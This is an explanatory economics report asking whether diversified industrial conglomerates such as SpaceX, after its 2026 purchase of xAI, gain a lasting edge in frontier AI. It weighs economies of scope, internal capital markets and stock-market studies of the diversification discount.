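# Do diversified industrial conglomerates gain a lasting edge in frontier AI?

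## What counts as an industrial conglomerate and as a lasting edge

A conglomerate is a company that owns businesses in several industries and runs them under one management. Some of the firms that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) are conglomerates. Alphabet, which owns Google, sells advertising, cloud computing and phones alongside its Gemini models. SpaceX launches rockets, sells satellite internet and trains the Grok models. Anthropic and OpenAI do little besides AI. Economists have argued for decades about whether diversification improves a company's performance. In AI, the question is whether conglomerates build better models and, if they do, whether they can stay ahead.

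In February 2026 SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, bought xAI, the AI developer Musk had founded three years earlier. Fortune (2026) gave the reported value of the combined company as $1.25 trillion. The purchase included X, the social network formerly called Twitter. In October SpaceX and Tesla, the electric-car and robot maker that Musk also runs, formed committees to explore merging. The Financial Times described the proposed company as a "new type of 21st-century conglomerate", according to Mathis (2026) in *Elon Musk could consolidate his power in SpaceX-Tesla megamerger*. On 7 December the companies called off the talks because they could not agree on valuation and other terms, according to Reuters' *Tesla, SpaceX suddenly end mega-merger talks over valuation deadlock* (2026).

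In *SpaceX, xAI merger signals Big Tech's evolution*, the technology journalist Reed Albergotti (2026) predicted that the February purchase would be the start of a wider shift in which software companies turn into industrial giants, because AI needs so much energy and hardware. He expected Google, Meta and Microsoft to look seriously at buying space companies. He also gave the opposing case, that the Earth has plenty of fuel and minerals for data centres and that putting them in orbit faces enormous technical and financial hurdles. Much of the disagreement about conglomerates in AI is about whether physical inputs are scarce. If they are, a company that makes physical things may have an advantage, but it probably doesn't if anyone with money can order the same hardware from ordinary suppliers.

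### Models and compute

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers find good values for those numbers through training, in which a computer repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers slightly, across trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on tasks that people or programs can grade. Running the finished model for users, which engineers call inference, is a separate expense. Training and inference both need specialised chips, data centres and electricity. The industry calls this capacity compute, and analysts often count it in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

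A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The definition needs a date because a model at the frontier in January may be well behind it by December. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, defines a frontier model in its glossary as a leading-edge large language model "such as Grok", but only a comparison with other models can show whether Grok is at the frontier.

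A focused developer is a company whose main business is building and selling AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek. These companies are the natural comparison for any claim about the effects of a conglomerate's breadth.

### What makes a conglomerate

People use the word "conglomerate" loosely. Fridson (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of the Conglomerates*, found newspapers applying it to General Motors and the cereal maker WK Kellogg, which are merely large. Under the strict usage, Fridson counted only two companies in the S&P 500 share index labelled "industrial conglomerate", 3M and Honeywell, and Honeywell was splitting itself into three. Neither builds frontier models, so the strict usage would leave almost nothing to investigate. The economic historian Marc Levinson, in *The Conglomerate Isn't Dead Yet*, counted Apple, Alibaba, Amazon and the shipping company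 Maersk as conglomerates because they keep moving into new products and markets instead of staying with one "core competency". This wider sense is more useful for AI because it covers most of the diversified firms that train large models.

A business group is a set of legally separate companies under common control, such as a Korean chaebol, which is usually controlled by a family. Inside one company, headquarters can order cash or chips moved from one division to another. Between two companies, the same transfer needs a contract, and shareholders on either side may object to its terms. Musk's companies show the difference. He holds more than 80 percent of the votes at SpaceX but only about a fifth of Tesla's stock, according to Reuters, and one analyst said the merger failed because Tesla's committee was able to turn it down. xAI is now a division of SpaceX, while Tesla remains a separate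 partner that can refuse a deal.

### From Textron to the digital groups

The modern American conglomerate began in the 1950s, when Royal Little, who ran the textile company Textron, decided that textiles had poor prospects and started buying firms that made helicopters, chain saws and plywood. Others went further in the 1960s. Ling-Temco-Vought, which James Ling had started as an electrical contracting business, at its peak had interests in aerospace, steel, meat packing, car rental and pharmaceuticals. Antitrust law was part of the reason. *Conglomerate Restructuring in the 1980's*, by Brumagim and Klavans, cites Scherer and Ross's suggestion that enforcement had limited some large companies to growth through unrelated businesses. Fashion also played a part, as managers came to think of the firm as a portfolio. By 1980, fewer than a quarter of the 500 largest industrial corporations in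 the United States made all their sales within a single broadly defined industry.

The decline started before that peak. The historian Robert Sobel, cited in Financial History (2026), dated the end of the conglomerate era to 1970, when Penn Central went bankrupt. Penn Central was a railway company that also owned the Waldorf Astoria Hotel, and its collapse drew attention to dubious accounting at several conglomerates. The large-scale retreat came in the 1980s, when takeover buyers broke up many of these firms. In the second half of that decade, the average number of industries per American firm fell 14 percent and the share of firms in a single industry rose 54 percent, according to *Industrial De-Diversification and its Consequences for Productivity*. In 2021, Quartz reported that General Electric, the best-known survivor, had decided to split into three.

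To explain the retreat of conglomerates, Scherer and Ross pointed to looser antitrust enforcement, which let companies buy firms closer to their own line of business. The finance professor Gordon Phillips, in Tuck's *How the Tech Giants Became Modern Conglomerates*, gave the conventional account, in which conglomerates existed to move money from cash-rich businesses to cash-poor ones and lost their purpose once American capital markets could do the same. In the model in *Technological Specialization and the Decline of Diversified Firms* (2018), businesses in different industries have less to offer each other as technologies become more specialised, so fewer diversified firms survive.

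These explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If capital markets made the conglomerate redundant, a rich parent company adds little while outside investors will fund AI developers directly. If specialisation caused the conglomerates' retreat, AI might reverse the trend, because the same model can work on rocket design, customer service and factory scheduling. The evidence on the retreat does not show which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

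Diversified firms did come back, in a different form. Phillips and Gerard Hoberg measured the range of related products each firm sells by applying a language model to the business descriptions in annual reports, and found that the average firm's scope grew by roughly 60 percent between 1989 and 2017. This is compatible with the 1980s figures because the two studies cover different years and measure different things. Standard databases classify firms by industry code, and according to Phillips they still listed Apple under computers long after it began selling phones and music. Firms also broadened mainly through research and development, and less through acquisitions. They expanded into related products, whereas Ling's steel mills and meat packers had little in common besides their owner.

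The older kind of conglomerate never disappeared outside the United States. Organizations and Markets' *Business Groups in the US* (2013) summarises the explanation of Khanna and Palepu, who studied business groups in emerging economies. They argue that where markets for capital and labour work badly, firms do for themselves what they would otherwise buy.

### Industrial conglomerates and digital groups

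This report distinguishes industrial conglomerates from digital groups. An industrial conglomerate's holdings include physical businesses such as manufacturing, energy, transport or space. SpaceX is one, and so are Samsung, SK and LG in South Korea, Hitachi in Japan, Siemens in Germany and Reliance in India. The Korean firms are also business groups. A digital group is a diversified firm built mainly on software, cloud services, advertising or online retail, such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon or Alibaba. The two categories overlap, since Amazon sells space on its own fleet of cargo jets and SpaceX owns a social network.

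The distinction matters because a digital group's ordinary business is already close to AI. Cloud companies build data centres whether or not they train models, and search engines and office software are places to put a chatbot. A shipyard or a turbine factory is further away. It can offer something rarer, perhaps engineering data that nobody outside has, but that data needs a good deal of work before a model can learn from it. Phillips advised managers to expand only into products tightly related to what the firm already does. By that standard, Alphabet's success with AI would be weak evidence about Hitachi's chances.

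### The case for breadth and the case against

Supporters of the conglomerate point to four advantages.

- **Money.** Profitable divisions can pay for AI before AI pays for itself. Economists call the process by which headquarters moves funds and equipment between divisions an internal capital market.
- **Compute.** A group that builds its own data centres, power supply or chips may get capacity sooner or more cheaply than a customer would.
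- **A captive problem stream.** The group's other businesses supply real tasks, data and feedback, which developers can use to train and test models.
- **A captive channel.** The group already owns products that people use, and can put its AI in front of them.

SpaceX made most of this argument in its prospectus, where it wrote that owning its compute lets it train models faster and at lower cost, and described X as a "distribution and data engine" for its AI. Its own figures are more mixed. Starlink, the satellite internet service, accounts for most of a segment that earned $4.4 billion from operations in 2025. The AI segment lost $6.4 billion that year, counting xAI's results from before the purchase, and had capital expenditure of $12.7 billion. Starlink's profits alone could not have covered the AI segment's losses and investment. Distribution through X also has limits. X and Grok together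 had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, but only about 117 million, roughly a fifth, used Grok's AI features.

Sceptics worry that headquarters will allocate money badly, for instance by funding a weak AI division the chief executive is fond of after outside investors would have stopped. They also worry that managers will spread their attention too thinly. Levinson wrote that General Electric prided itself on managers who could run anything, yet those managers failed to grasp how digital technology would change manufacturing. He blamed arrogance more than diversification. That distinction is fair, but a firm that believes it can run anything is also likely to diversify.

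The objection that seems hardest to answer is that rivals can rent a conglomerate's compute. ICT Business reported that SpaceX sells compute to Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, which all develop their own models. A single buyer accounted for 19.5 percent of SpaceX's $7.81 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1.5 billion, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* inferred that the buyer was Anthropic. So a focused developer can evidently buy a share of whatever SpaceX gains from building data centres quickly.

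### The test for a lasting edge

A lasting edge is a lead in AI capability that comes from the owner's range of businesses and persists even when rivals try to copy, rent or buy the same advantages.

*Capability.* The lead has to show up in what the models can do, compared with other models at the same date. SpaceX wrote that Grok reached frontier-level results on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, within two years of Grok's first release, faster than other leading developers had reported. That is real progress, but it shows that Grok caught up quickly, not that it was ahead, and a late starter can learn from what others have already worked out.

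To count as a conglomerate's edge, an advantage must come from breadth and not from size alone. Some focused developers also have a lot of money, so if a group's model is better only because the group bought more chips, any company with the same budget could have done as well. The right comparison therefore holds size fixed. *Industrial De-Diversification* did this for American factories and found that, among parent firms with the same number of plants, productivity was lower where the parent operated in more industries. There are too few AI developers for so clean a comparison, but the same logic applies.

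If a group's breadth does give it a better model, rivals will try to build, rent or buy the same advantage. SpaceX itself has an announced $60 billion deal for the coding tool Cursor, so at least some problem streams and customer bases are for sale. There is no agreed number of months after which a lead counts as lasting, but one that disappears with the next round of model releases clearly does not.

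A conglomerate can fail this test and still do very well out of AI, because revenue, share price and capability are different outcomes. SpaceX's revenue rose 92 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). Part of that revenue came from renting compute to competitors, which may well have improved the competitors' models. That summer, SpaceX's shares lost roughly half their value from their June peak. Fortune (2026) attributed the fall to several worries, including the prospects for space travel, the Grok chatbot, heavy spending on infrastructure and research, and the approaching date on which insiders could sell. Because a share price reflects all of these factors, it doesn't measure the quality of a company's models.

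Tesla's 12 percent fall on the day the merger talks ended is just as hard to interpret. Investors may have thought the combined company would build better AI, or they may equally have hoped that SpaceX would pay a generous price for their shares.

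## Economic theory on when one owner does better than many

Economists usually defend diversified firms by pointing to resources that their businesses can share. A company that trains a language model for its search engine can put the same model in its phones and pay for the training only once. Economists call the savings from producing several things in one firm, instead of in separate firms, economies of scope.

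### The cost condition

John Panzar and Robert Willig gave the idea an exact form in work they published between 1977 and 1981. Write C(a,b) for the lowest cost at which one firm can make an amount a of one product and an amount b of another. There are economies of scope when

C(a,b) < C(a,0) + C(0,b)

The right-hand side is the total cost of two specialised firms, each making only one of the products. Suppose training a model costs 12 and running it costs 2 for each product. Two firms that each train their own model spend 14 apiece, or 28 together. One firm that uses one model for both products spends 16.

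According to Jovanovic's *The Diversification of Production* (1993), Panzar and Willig also proved that economies of scope exist exactly when products share an input. The input might be a machine, a brand or a management team. A trained model is an unusually pure example, because using it in one product takes nothing away from its use in another. But a chip answering search queries can't train the next model at the same time, so a group with many businesses saves on chips mainly by filling idle hours or by buying in bulk, and bulk buying is an advantage of size rather than scope.

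The savings may also be small. *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs* (Koh and Raval, 2025) used American data from the 1970s to simulate mergers between manufacturers whose products did not overlap, and found that pooling shared inputs raised revenue by only 1.5 to 2.4 percent on average. The study covered capital, management and marketing but did not measure shared know-how, which probably matters most in AI.

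### Why sharing does not require one owner

David Teece raised the main objection in 1980, which is that the condition above compares costs and does not require a single owner. His example was a fruit grower with grass between the trees. Sheep can graze there, so producing fruit and sheep on the same land costs less than producing them on separate land. But the grower can lease the grass to a sheep farmer instead of raising sheep himself. In the same way, a company with useful know-how can license it.

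A case for common ownership needs a reason why leasing or licensing would fail. Teece (1982), in *Towards An Economic Theory Of The Multiproduct Firm*, argued that know-how often provides one. A firm that has learned to do something well often has spare capacity to do more of it. Its knowledge is fungible, meaning that it works for more than one product, but also tacit, meaning that staff can use it without being able to write it all down. Such knowledge is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge its worth until they have seen it, and then they have less reason to pay. They may also need help from the seller's engineers, on terms that are hard to fix in advance. Under those conditions, the firm may do better to enter the second business itself.

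A finished AI model is among the easier kinds of know-how to sell. The developer keeps it on its own servers, and customers send in questions and pay by the amount of text. They can test the model before committing, without ever seeing how it works inside. A shipyard that wants to use a good model therefore has little need to belong to the same group as the developer.

Trade in the other direction is harder. A turbine maker may have decades of records on failed designs and engineers who can tell a promising design from a bad one. An AI developer would like to train on the records and the engineers' judgment. But it can't tell what the records are worth before seeing them, and the turbine maker must worry that a model trained on them will help its competitors. A common owner doesn't face that conflict. Teece's reasoning therefore supports a captive problem stream better than it supports a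 captive channel.

In his model of diversified firms, Jovanovic assumed that different products often use the same technology and that knowledge moves more freely inside firms than between them. The first assumption looks safe for AI. The second seems doubtful for finished AI models but more plausible for engineering data.

### Research with unexpected results

In his 1959 paper *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, Richard Nelson argued that diversified companies have more reason to pay for basic research. Nobody can predict where such research will lead, he argued, and its results are often useful far from the field where the work began. A company with one product will usually have no use for them, while a company active in many fields is more likely to have a business where they fit, so it can expect to earn more from the same research.

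Nylon illustrates Nelson's argument. Around 1930, DuPont chemists studying how large molecules form noticed that a rod dipped into one molten material drew out a filament. The company shifted the project to the filaments, and nylon later went into textiles, cars and military equipment, all industries in which DuPont operated. Michael Gort, an economist whom Jovanovic quotes, stressed that the benefit depends more on the range of a firm's products than on how much it produces or invests. Nelson's argument is therefore one of the few about breadth rather than size.

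The benefit has limits even for broad firms. In *Back to Basics*, Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2013) built Nelson's idea into a model of the whole economy and estimated it with data on French firms. They found that 89 percent of the benefits of basic research to other industries went uncaptured by the firms doing it, although many of those firms operated in several industries.

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson wrote that he had been too ready to believe that basic researchers take no interest in practical uses. Studying the transistor changed his mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories had built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and the puzzle led Shockley to new physics. On this view, a company's factories may be valuable to its researchers as a source of questions as well as a place to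 use the answers.

The other complication, less favourable to conglomerates, is that a group may own exactly the right business for a discovery and still have managers who don't recognise the opportunity. In a separate survey, *The Economics of Invention*, Nelson (1959) observed that established firms had often failed to see the profit in radically new inventions, such as radio and the jet engine, so other people had to start new firms to develop them.

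I expect Nelson's argument to be weaker for AI models than for scientific results because developers can rent models out.

Nelson's argument concerned findings that a firm could not easily sell. But an AI developer can rent its model to customers in industries it knows nothing about, and those customers will find unexpected uses and pay for them. Training methods leak through publications and staff who change jobs, but they are mainly useful for training more models, so owning an industrial business such as a shipyard adds little to their value.

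### General-purpose technologies

In a 1995 paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg studied what they called general-purpose technologies, with semiconductors as a leading example. Many industries use these technologies, which keep improving and prompt their users to make further inventions. The technologies' wide usefulness is clear from the start, but their inventors collect too little of the benefit.

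A company that designs a better chip earns only what customers pay for it, while the firms that build computers and cars around it keep the rest of the gain. The designer therefore spends less on improving the chip than would be worthwhile for everyone together. Its customers also spend too little on their own inventions, because some of the benefit goes to the designer as extra chip sales. Each customer's purchases also help pay for better chips that benefit the other customers, but no customer considers this when deciding how much to buy. A single owner of the chip designer and its customers would take all of these gains into account.

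The same problem can decide whether anyone trains an AI model. Suppose that training costs 12 and that each of three businesses would gain 5 from using the model. None of them would train it alone, but an owner of all three would, because the combined gain is 15. A specialist that could charge each business only 60 percent of its gain, or 3, would collect 9 and so would not train the model either.

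| Who would train the model | Income or gain it collects | Training cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One business alone | 5 | 12 | Does not train |
| One owner of three businesses | 15 | 12 | Trains, with 3 left over |
| Specialist with three customers | 9 | 12 | Does not train |
| Specialist with five customers | 15 | 12 | Trains, with 3 left over |

Breadth matters here only when a specialist has few outside customers and can capture little of the value through contracts. The specialist could break even with three customers by charging them 80 percent of the gain, or with four by charging 60 percent.

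Having more customers also shrinks the relative advantage of an owner who sells to outsiders. A group that owns three of the businesses and sells the model to all the others at the specialist's price earns 6 more than a specialist serving the same market, because it keeps the remaining 40 percent of the gain in its own three businesses. The group earns 21 against the specialist's 15 if there are five businesses in total, and 306 against 300 if there are a hundred. The advantage stays large only if the group's own businesses gain far more from AI than a typical customer does, which is plausible for a search engine but less plausible for a shipyard.

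Once a specialist is selling the model, the owner of three businesses should buy it for 9 rather than train its own for 12. If the owner trains one anyway and the market has only five businesses, the specialist is left with two customers, who together pay 6, and it fails. The owner would then have removed a rival without having a better model, an outcome that competition lawyers study as foreclosure.

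The three businesses could also stay separate and split the cost, each paying 4 and keeping 1. Teece's objection applies here too, since a joint venture gets the same result as a merger. But agreement may be difficult. All three have to join, because two would gain only 10 between them, so any one of them can hold out for better terms. With a fourth business, three would be enough, so each might instead hope that the others will pay. A common owner avoids the bargaining. But if belonging to the group costs each business more than 1, for instance because headquarters manages it badly, the whole surplus is lost.

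### How headquarters divides the money

Much of the theory of bad management in conglomerates concerns the internal capital market, but Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, gave the favourable account. Projects compete for limited funds, and headquarters can fund the most promising ones. Headquarters can take money from one division and give it to another, whereas a bank can refuse a loan but has no authority to move money between its borrowers.

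A group can create value by moving money between its divisions. For example, two divisions can each raise 1 from outside investors. In the strong division, the first 1 invested returns 3 and the second returns 2. In the weak one, the first returns 1.2. As separate companies they earn a total of 4.2, but if headquarters moves all the money to the strong division, they earn 5. Stein argued that the group gains even though investors have lent it nothing extra.

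The argument depends on headquarters knowing which division is strong. Stein concluded that internal capital markets may sometimes work better when headquarters oversees a small and focused set of projects. One reason is that headquarters tends to make similar mistakes when judging similar projects. A chief executive who is too optimistic about two AI model designs may still rank them correctly. Comparing a training run with a new rocket is harder because errors in judging one have little to do with errors in judging the other.

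Scharfstein and Stein (2000) argue in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* that division managers can spend their time lobbying or making themselves harder to replace instead of running their divisions. Managers of weak divisions have less to lose by this, since time spent running a weak division produces less. The chief executive has to keep them content and, being an employee of the shareholders too, may prefer to give them a larger investment budget instead of a larger salary. Strong divisions end up subsidising weak ones, which Scharfstein and Stein call a kind of socialism.

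Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales reached a related result in the same year, with a model of power struggles between divisions. When the divisions have similar resources and opportunities, money moves towards the better opportunities, but as the divisions become less alike, it can flow to the least efficient one. This is a problem for industrial conglomerates, whose divisions are very different from one another.

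Even a headquarters that always allocates money correctly can weaken its managers' incentives. In Brusco and Panunzi's *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets*, managers value having funds to invest, but they put less effort into earning them because headquarters may send the money to another division. In a group with a profitable satellite business and an expensive AI laboratory, this might slow progress in satellites, an effect that a study of the laboratory alone could miss.

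It is difficult to tell from a company's accounts which of these theories applies. SpaceX earns money from satellite internet and loses it on AI. This could be winner-picking, if the next dollar earns more in AI than in satellites, or a chief executive indulging a weak division. The losses don't rule out winner-picking, because Stein's winners are the projects with the best return on additional money, and a young project can have an excellent return on new money while making large losses overall. Focused developers have a milder version of the same problem, since they have to divide chips between research and paying customers, and their managers can lobby too.

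### Whether AI lets headquarters know enough

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because people on the spot hold much of the necessary knowledge and can't pass it on in time, or at all. The same difficulty limits a conglomerate. *Choosing Scope Over Focus*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that headquarters in traditional conglomerates mostly kept to finance, management development and decisions about expansion because it could not know enough about such diverse industries to do more. The article predicted that software platforms and machine learning would remove this limit and turn diversification into an advantage. As an example, it imagined a company something like General Electric, General Motors and General Dynamics combined, though General Electric later chose to break itself up.

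*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models when one owner does better than many. A simple example has two cafés, each with a local manager, and a headquarters. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns one. Contracts can't cover everything, so ownership determines what each side could fall back on in a dispute, which affects how much effort each puts into things like learning local tastes.

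Two numbers describe the situation. The first, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing. The second, α, is the share of the value of that effort that the manager could realise without headquarters, between 0 and 1. Let v be the value of a little more effort when a manager and headquarters work with one café. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward for the extra effort is λv/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and v/6 + αv/2 if the managers do. The fractions come from the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties might join. Central ownership gives the managers the stronger incentive when

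λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it is the owner, so central ownership is certainly better if coordination makes managers' effort valuable enough. If managers could realise a fifth of the value alone, coordination has to make their effort more than 1.6 times as valuable to meet this condition. Central ownership may be better even if the condition isn't met.

All this assumes that headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that if it can't, the managers should own the cafés, which is Hayek's conclusion. AI changes the answer because it can learn from sales records, sensor readings and transcripts of experts at work, giving headquarters knowledge that used to stay with the managers.

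AI also increases the amount that headquarters can process. Suppose there are N local businesses and headquarters can keep track of K of them. The condition then becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten businesses and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can follow five of them, and about 1.24 if it can follow all ten.

Conglomerates may struggle to meet this condition. λ measures how much the businesses depend on one another, and it may be close to 1 for a rocket factory and a social network. At exactly 1, the condition fails whatever the value of α. The case for central ownership would then have to rest on what headquarters itself contributes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's main historical examples are chains of similar shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies had a computer system that told each store when to mix dough and when to hand out samples. Walmart began linking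 its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. These cases support central control within one line of business, but they are weak evidence for a group that makes both ships and chatbots.

Other forces favor many owners. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that headquarters' knowledge can also spread outwards, which may make independent local businesses more workable. They add that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence and innovation, and frontier AI is in such a period now. Separate companies can also use AI, so if it makes it cheaper to run ten businesses from one office, it may also make it cheaper for ten companies to write contracts and check that the others are keeping them.

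Hayek's question is about whether AI makes diversified firms better. Even if it does, that would not imply that diversified firms make better AI.

### Quantities that the models leave open

Theory can identify what matters, such as the share of customers' gains that a developer can charge for, but the values have to be measured. The answer depends heavily on them, as Jovanovic's rough estimate that the same research is worth 1.025 to 1.3 times as much to a diversified firm as to a single-product firm shows. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that the computing used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If Jovanovic's multiplier applied to that computing, it would equal about two months of growth at the top of his range and less than a week at the bottom. This is only an illustration, because his figures come from older industries, but an advantage of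 a few days would be very hard to detect and easy for a rival to make up.

The cause of any advantage is also uncertain. Diversified firms tend to do more research relative to their sales, which is consistent with Nelson's argument. But Jovanovic noted that this pattern could also arise because large firms have the capital both to enter new markets and to pay for research.

These economic models also give little guidance on how long a lead would last, since most of them compare arrangements at a single moment. In the worked example, the owner of three businesses trains an AI model only once. If the next model costs 24 and each business still gains 5, the owner will not train it for its own use, because the total gain would be only 15. A specialist that charges each customer 60 percent of the gain will train it if it has found at least nine customers by then.

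## Stock-market studies of diversified firms

Theory gives reasons for and against common ownership, so financial economists have looked at what investors pay for diversified firms. If a group adds value to its businesses, it should be worth more than they would be as separate companies. Those separate companies don't exist, so researchers have to estimate their value from other firms, and the answer depends heavily on which firms they choose.

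### Measuring the discount

The standard method comes from Berger and Ofek (1995), in *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value*. It compares each segment, meaning a line of business that a company reports separately in its accounts, with focused firms in the same industry. For each focused firm, the researcher divides total value (the market value of the shares plus the debt) by annual sales. The median of these ratios is the industry's multiple. The measure of the discount, called excess value, is

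excess value = ln( actual value / sum of [segment sales × median multiple of focused firms] )

where ln is the natural logarithm. A negative result is a discount and a positive one a premium.

For example, a group might have sales of 10 in one industry and 5 in another. If focused firms trade at 2 times sales in the first industry and 4 times sales in the second, each segment should be worth 20 and the group 40. If investors value the group at 34.6, the ratio of actual to expected value is 0.865, and the excess value, the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about -0.145. The group is then worth 13.5 percent less than its parts.

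Berger and Ofek found that diversification reduced the value of American firms by an average of 13 to 15 percent between 1986 and 1991. According to Villalonga's *Research Roundtable Discussion*, a guide to the dispute for business teachers, the higher figure came to about $250 billion for the firms in their sample. The loss was smaller when a firm's segments belonged to the same broad industry. Berger and Ofek attributed part of it to overinvestment and subsidies between divisions, as theories of badly run internal capital markets predict.

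A year earlier, Lang and Stulz (1994), in *Tobin's q, Corporate Diversification, and Firm Performance*, reached a similar result using a different measure. Tobin's q is a firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets, for which researchers usually substitute the assets' value in the accounts. Between 1978 and 1990, focused firms had an average q of about 1.5, and diversified firms' q was 0.27 to 0.54 lower. Lang and Stulz also found that firms that chose to diversify had been performing worse before diversifying than firms that did not.

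### Firms that were already weak

The main objection to the discount is that firms may already have been worth less than their peers before they diversified. Suppose a company is worth 88 percent as much as its peers, moves into a more promising industry and rises to 90 percent. A researcher who compares it with its peers only afterwards will find a 10 percent discount, even though diversifying helped.

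Campa and Kedia (2002), in *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, tried to remove this effect with three statistical techniques. Such techniques compare firms that were about equally likely to diversify, or look for outside circumstances that push firms to diversify without otherwise affecting their value. In American data from 1978 to 1996, the discount was 9 to 13 percent before correction. It shrank with every technique, and according to Villalonga's summary, the corrected estimates ranged from zero to a premium of 30 percent. These results are good evidence that diversification did not cause all of the original discount, but the estimates vary too widely to be good evidence for any particular premium.

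Diversified firms also tend to buy companies that already trade at a discount. In *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?*, Graham, Lemmon and Wolf questioned whether focused firms are a fair benchmark for the divisions that conglomerates acquire. By Villalonga's account of their results, at least half of the diversification discount appears because the acquired businesses were already discounted before the purchase.

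Hund, Monk and Tice, in *The Berger-Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching*, disagree with the selection explanation. Their sample has 102,497 annual observations from 1977 to 2016, compared with Berger and Ofek's 15,287. They still found a discount of about 11 percent by the standard method, and matching firms by their likelihood of diversifying left it nearly unchanged. They attribute the discount to differences in size and age. Investors pay less per dollar of sales for large, old firms than for small, young ones, and the standard method compares diversified firms with composites that have, on average, about a fifteenth of their sales and less than a third of their age.

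In one example, a group has sales of $400 million, split equally between two segments. Firms with $400 million in sales trade at about 1.60 times sales, while firms with $200 million trade at 1.78 times. Comparing the group with two firms half its size therefore produces a discount of 10.7 percent, even if the group is just as well run.

Hund and colleagues then ran a placebo test that replaced each diversified firm with a focused firm of similar size. The focused firms still showed a discount of 10.6 percent. The diversified firms' discount was larger, at 15.2 percent, but the difference came mostly from very small firms and was not statistically significant among firms with more than $250 million in sales. When Hund and colleagues matched firms on sales and age, diversified firms had a premium, which became insignificant once the researchers added further controls.

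Their first version of the new measure ignores industry to get a better match on size, but the results were similar when they also matched firms by industry. The daily returns of diversified firms also moved far more closely with those of firms of similar sales and age than with those of Berger and Ofek's comparison firms. The test for a lasting edge also requires holding size fixed.

By the traditional measure, diversified firms did best during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but by the new one they did worst then and best at the height of the financial crisis a decade later. The new pattern fits the idea that a group's main advantage is its ability to supply money when outside investors won't, an advantage that matters little during an AI boom.

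None of these studies shows that investors would gain from breaking up the average group. Share prices tend to rise when companies announce that they will spin off unrelated businesses, but Villalonga notes that most studies also found rises after diversifying acquisitions. She thinks investors welcome almost any change of strategy at a company that has been doing badly. A single day's price movement, such as Tesla's fall when its talks with SpaceX ended, is even weaker evidence for or against a break-up.

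### What counts as one business

All these comparisons depend on knowing which industries a firm is in, and company accounts are a poor guide. Under the American rules of the time, firms had to report a segment separately only if it made up at least 10 percent of sales, assets or profits, so no firm had to report more than ten. Managers also had considerable freedom to decide which activities to group together.

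Villalonga (2004), in *Diversification Discount or Premium?*, compared the segments reported in company accounts with census records of what each American workplace did. She applied Lang and Stulz's method to the same firms with both sources, using 12,708 annual observations from 1989 to 1996. Diversified firms had a Tobin's q 0.18 below that of comparable focused firms when she used the company segments, but 0.28 above it when she used the census records.

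The average firm reported 1.7 segments but had 7.9 lines of business, and the maximum was 133. In their accounts, 64 percent of the firms looked focused, but only 21 percent had a single business in the census data. Many firms that earlier studies treated as focused were therefore diversified.

Villalonga thinks two explanations for the reversal are probably both right. One is that census records show expansion into related businesses, which investors may like, while segment data mostly show combinations of unrelated ones. The other is that diversified firms group their activities in ways that make them look worse than focused competitors. The premium was not statistically significant for purely manufacturing firms, so her result is weaker evidence of a premium for industrial conglomerates than for diversified firms in general.

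Accounting can also distort the comparison. *Valuation-driven profit transfer among corporate segments* (2014) found that companies report unusually high profits in segments whose industries have high valuations, and that valuing each segment at its industry's multiple and adding up the results tends to overestimate what a conglomerate is worth. A group that can describe the same data centre as a cloud business or an AI business would have the same incentive to shift profits whenever investors pay more for AI. Debt can distort the comparison too. Combining businesses makes default less likely, which raises the value of the debt, but most studies use book value and so miss this gain. According to Villalonga's guide, one study that counted it found no discount.

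### The premium for related products

The strongest recent evidence in favour of breadth comes from Hoberg and Phillips (2025). *Scope, Scale, and Concentration* uses the text of annual reports to track the growth in firms' scope, and finds that investors valued broader firms more highly. Berger and Ofek found the opposite, but they measured a different kind of breadth.

A 2023 draft by Hoberg and Phillips uses a text-based measure to count the industries in which a company is active. They took a vocabulary for each of 300 industries, fixed as of 1997, and checked how much of it appeared in a company's description of its products. If the share passed a threshold, they counted the company as active in that industry. They set the threshold so that 2 percent of all possible firm-industry pairs passed it in 1997, an average of six industries per firm. The published version uses a more sophisticated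 technique that learns numerical representations of whole documents.

A company might look broader on such a measure just because it writes more about its products. But the scores predict how often companies state that they serve several markets much better than the number of reported segments does.

Success may also lead firms to expand. To reduce this problem, Hoberg and Phillips used circumstances outside each firm's control, such as how easily companies in its part of the economy could use their assets in neighbouring industries. Firms with better opportunities to broaden later had higher valuations and faster sales growth, but no higher return on assets. In their draft, they explain that a sensible firm enters its most profitable industries first, so later expansion is still worthwhile but earns a lower return.

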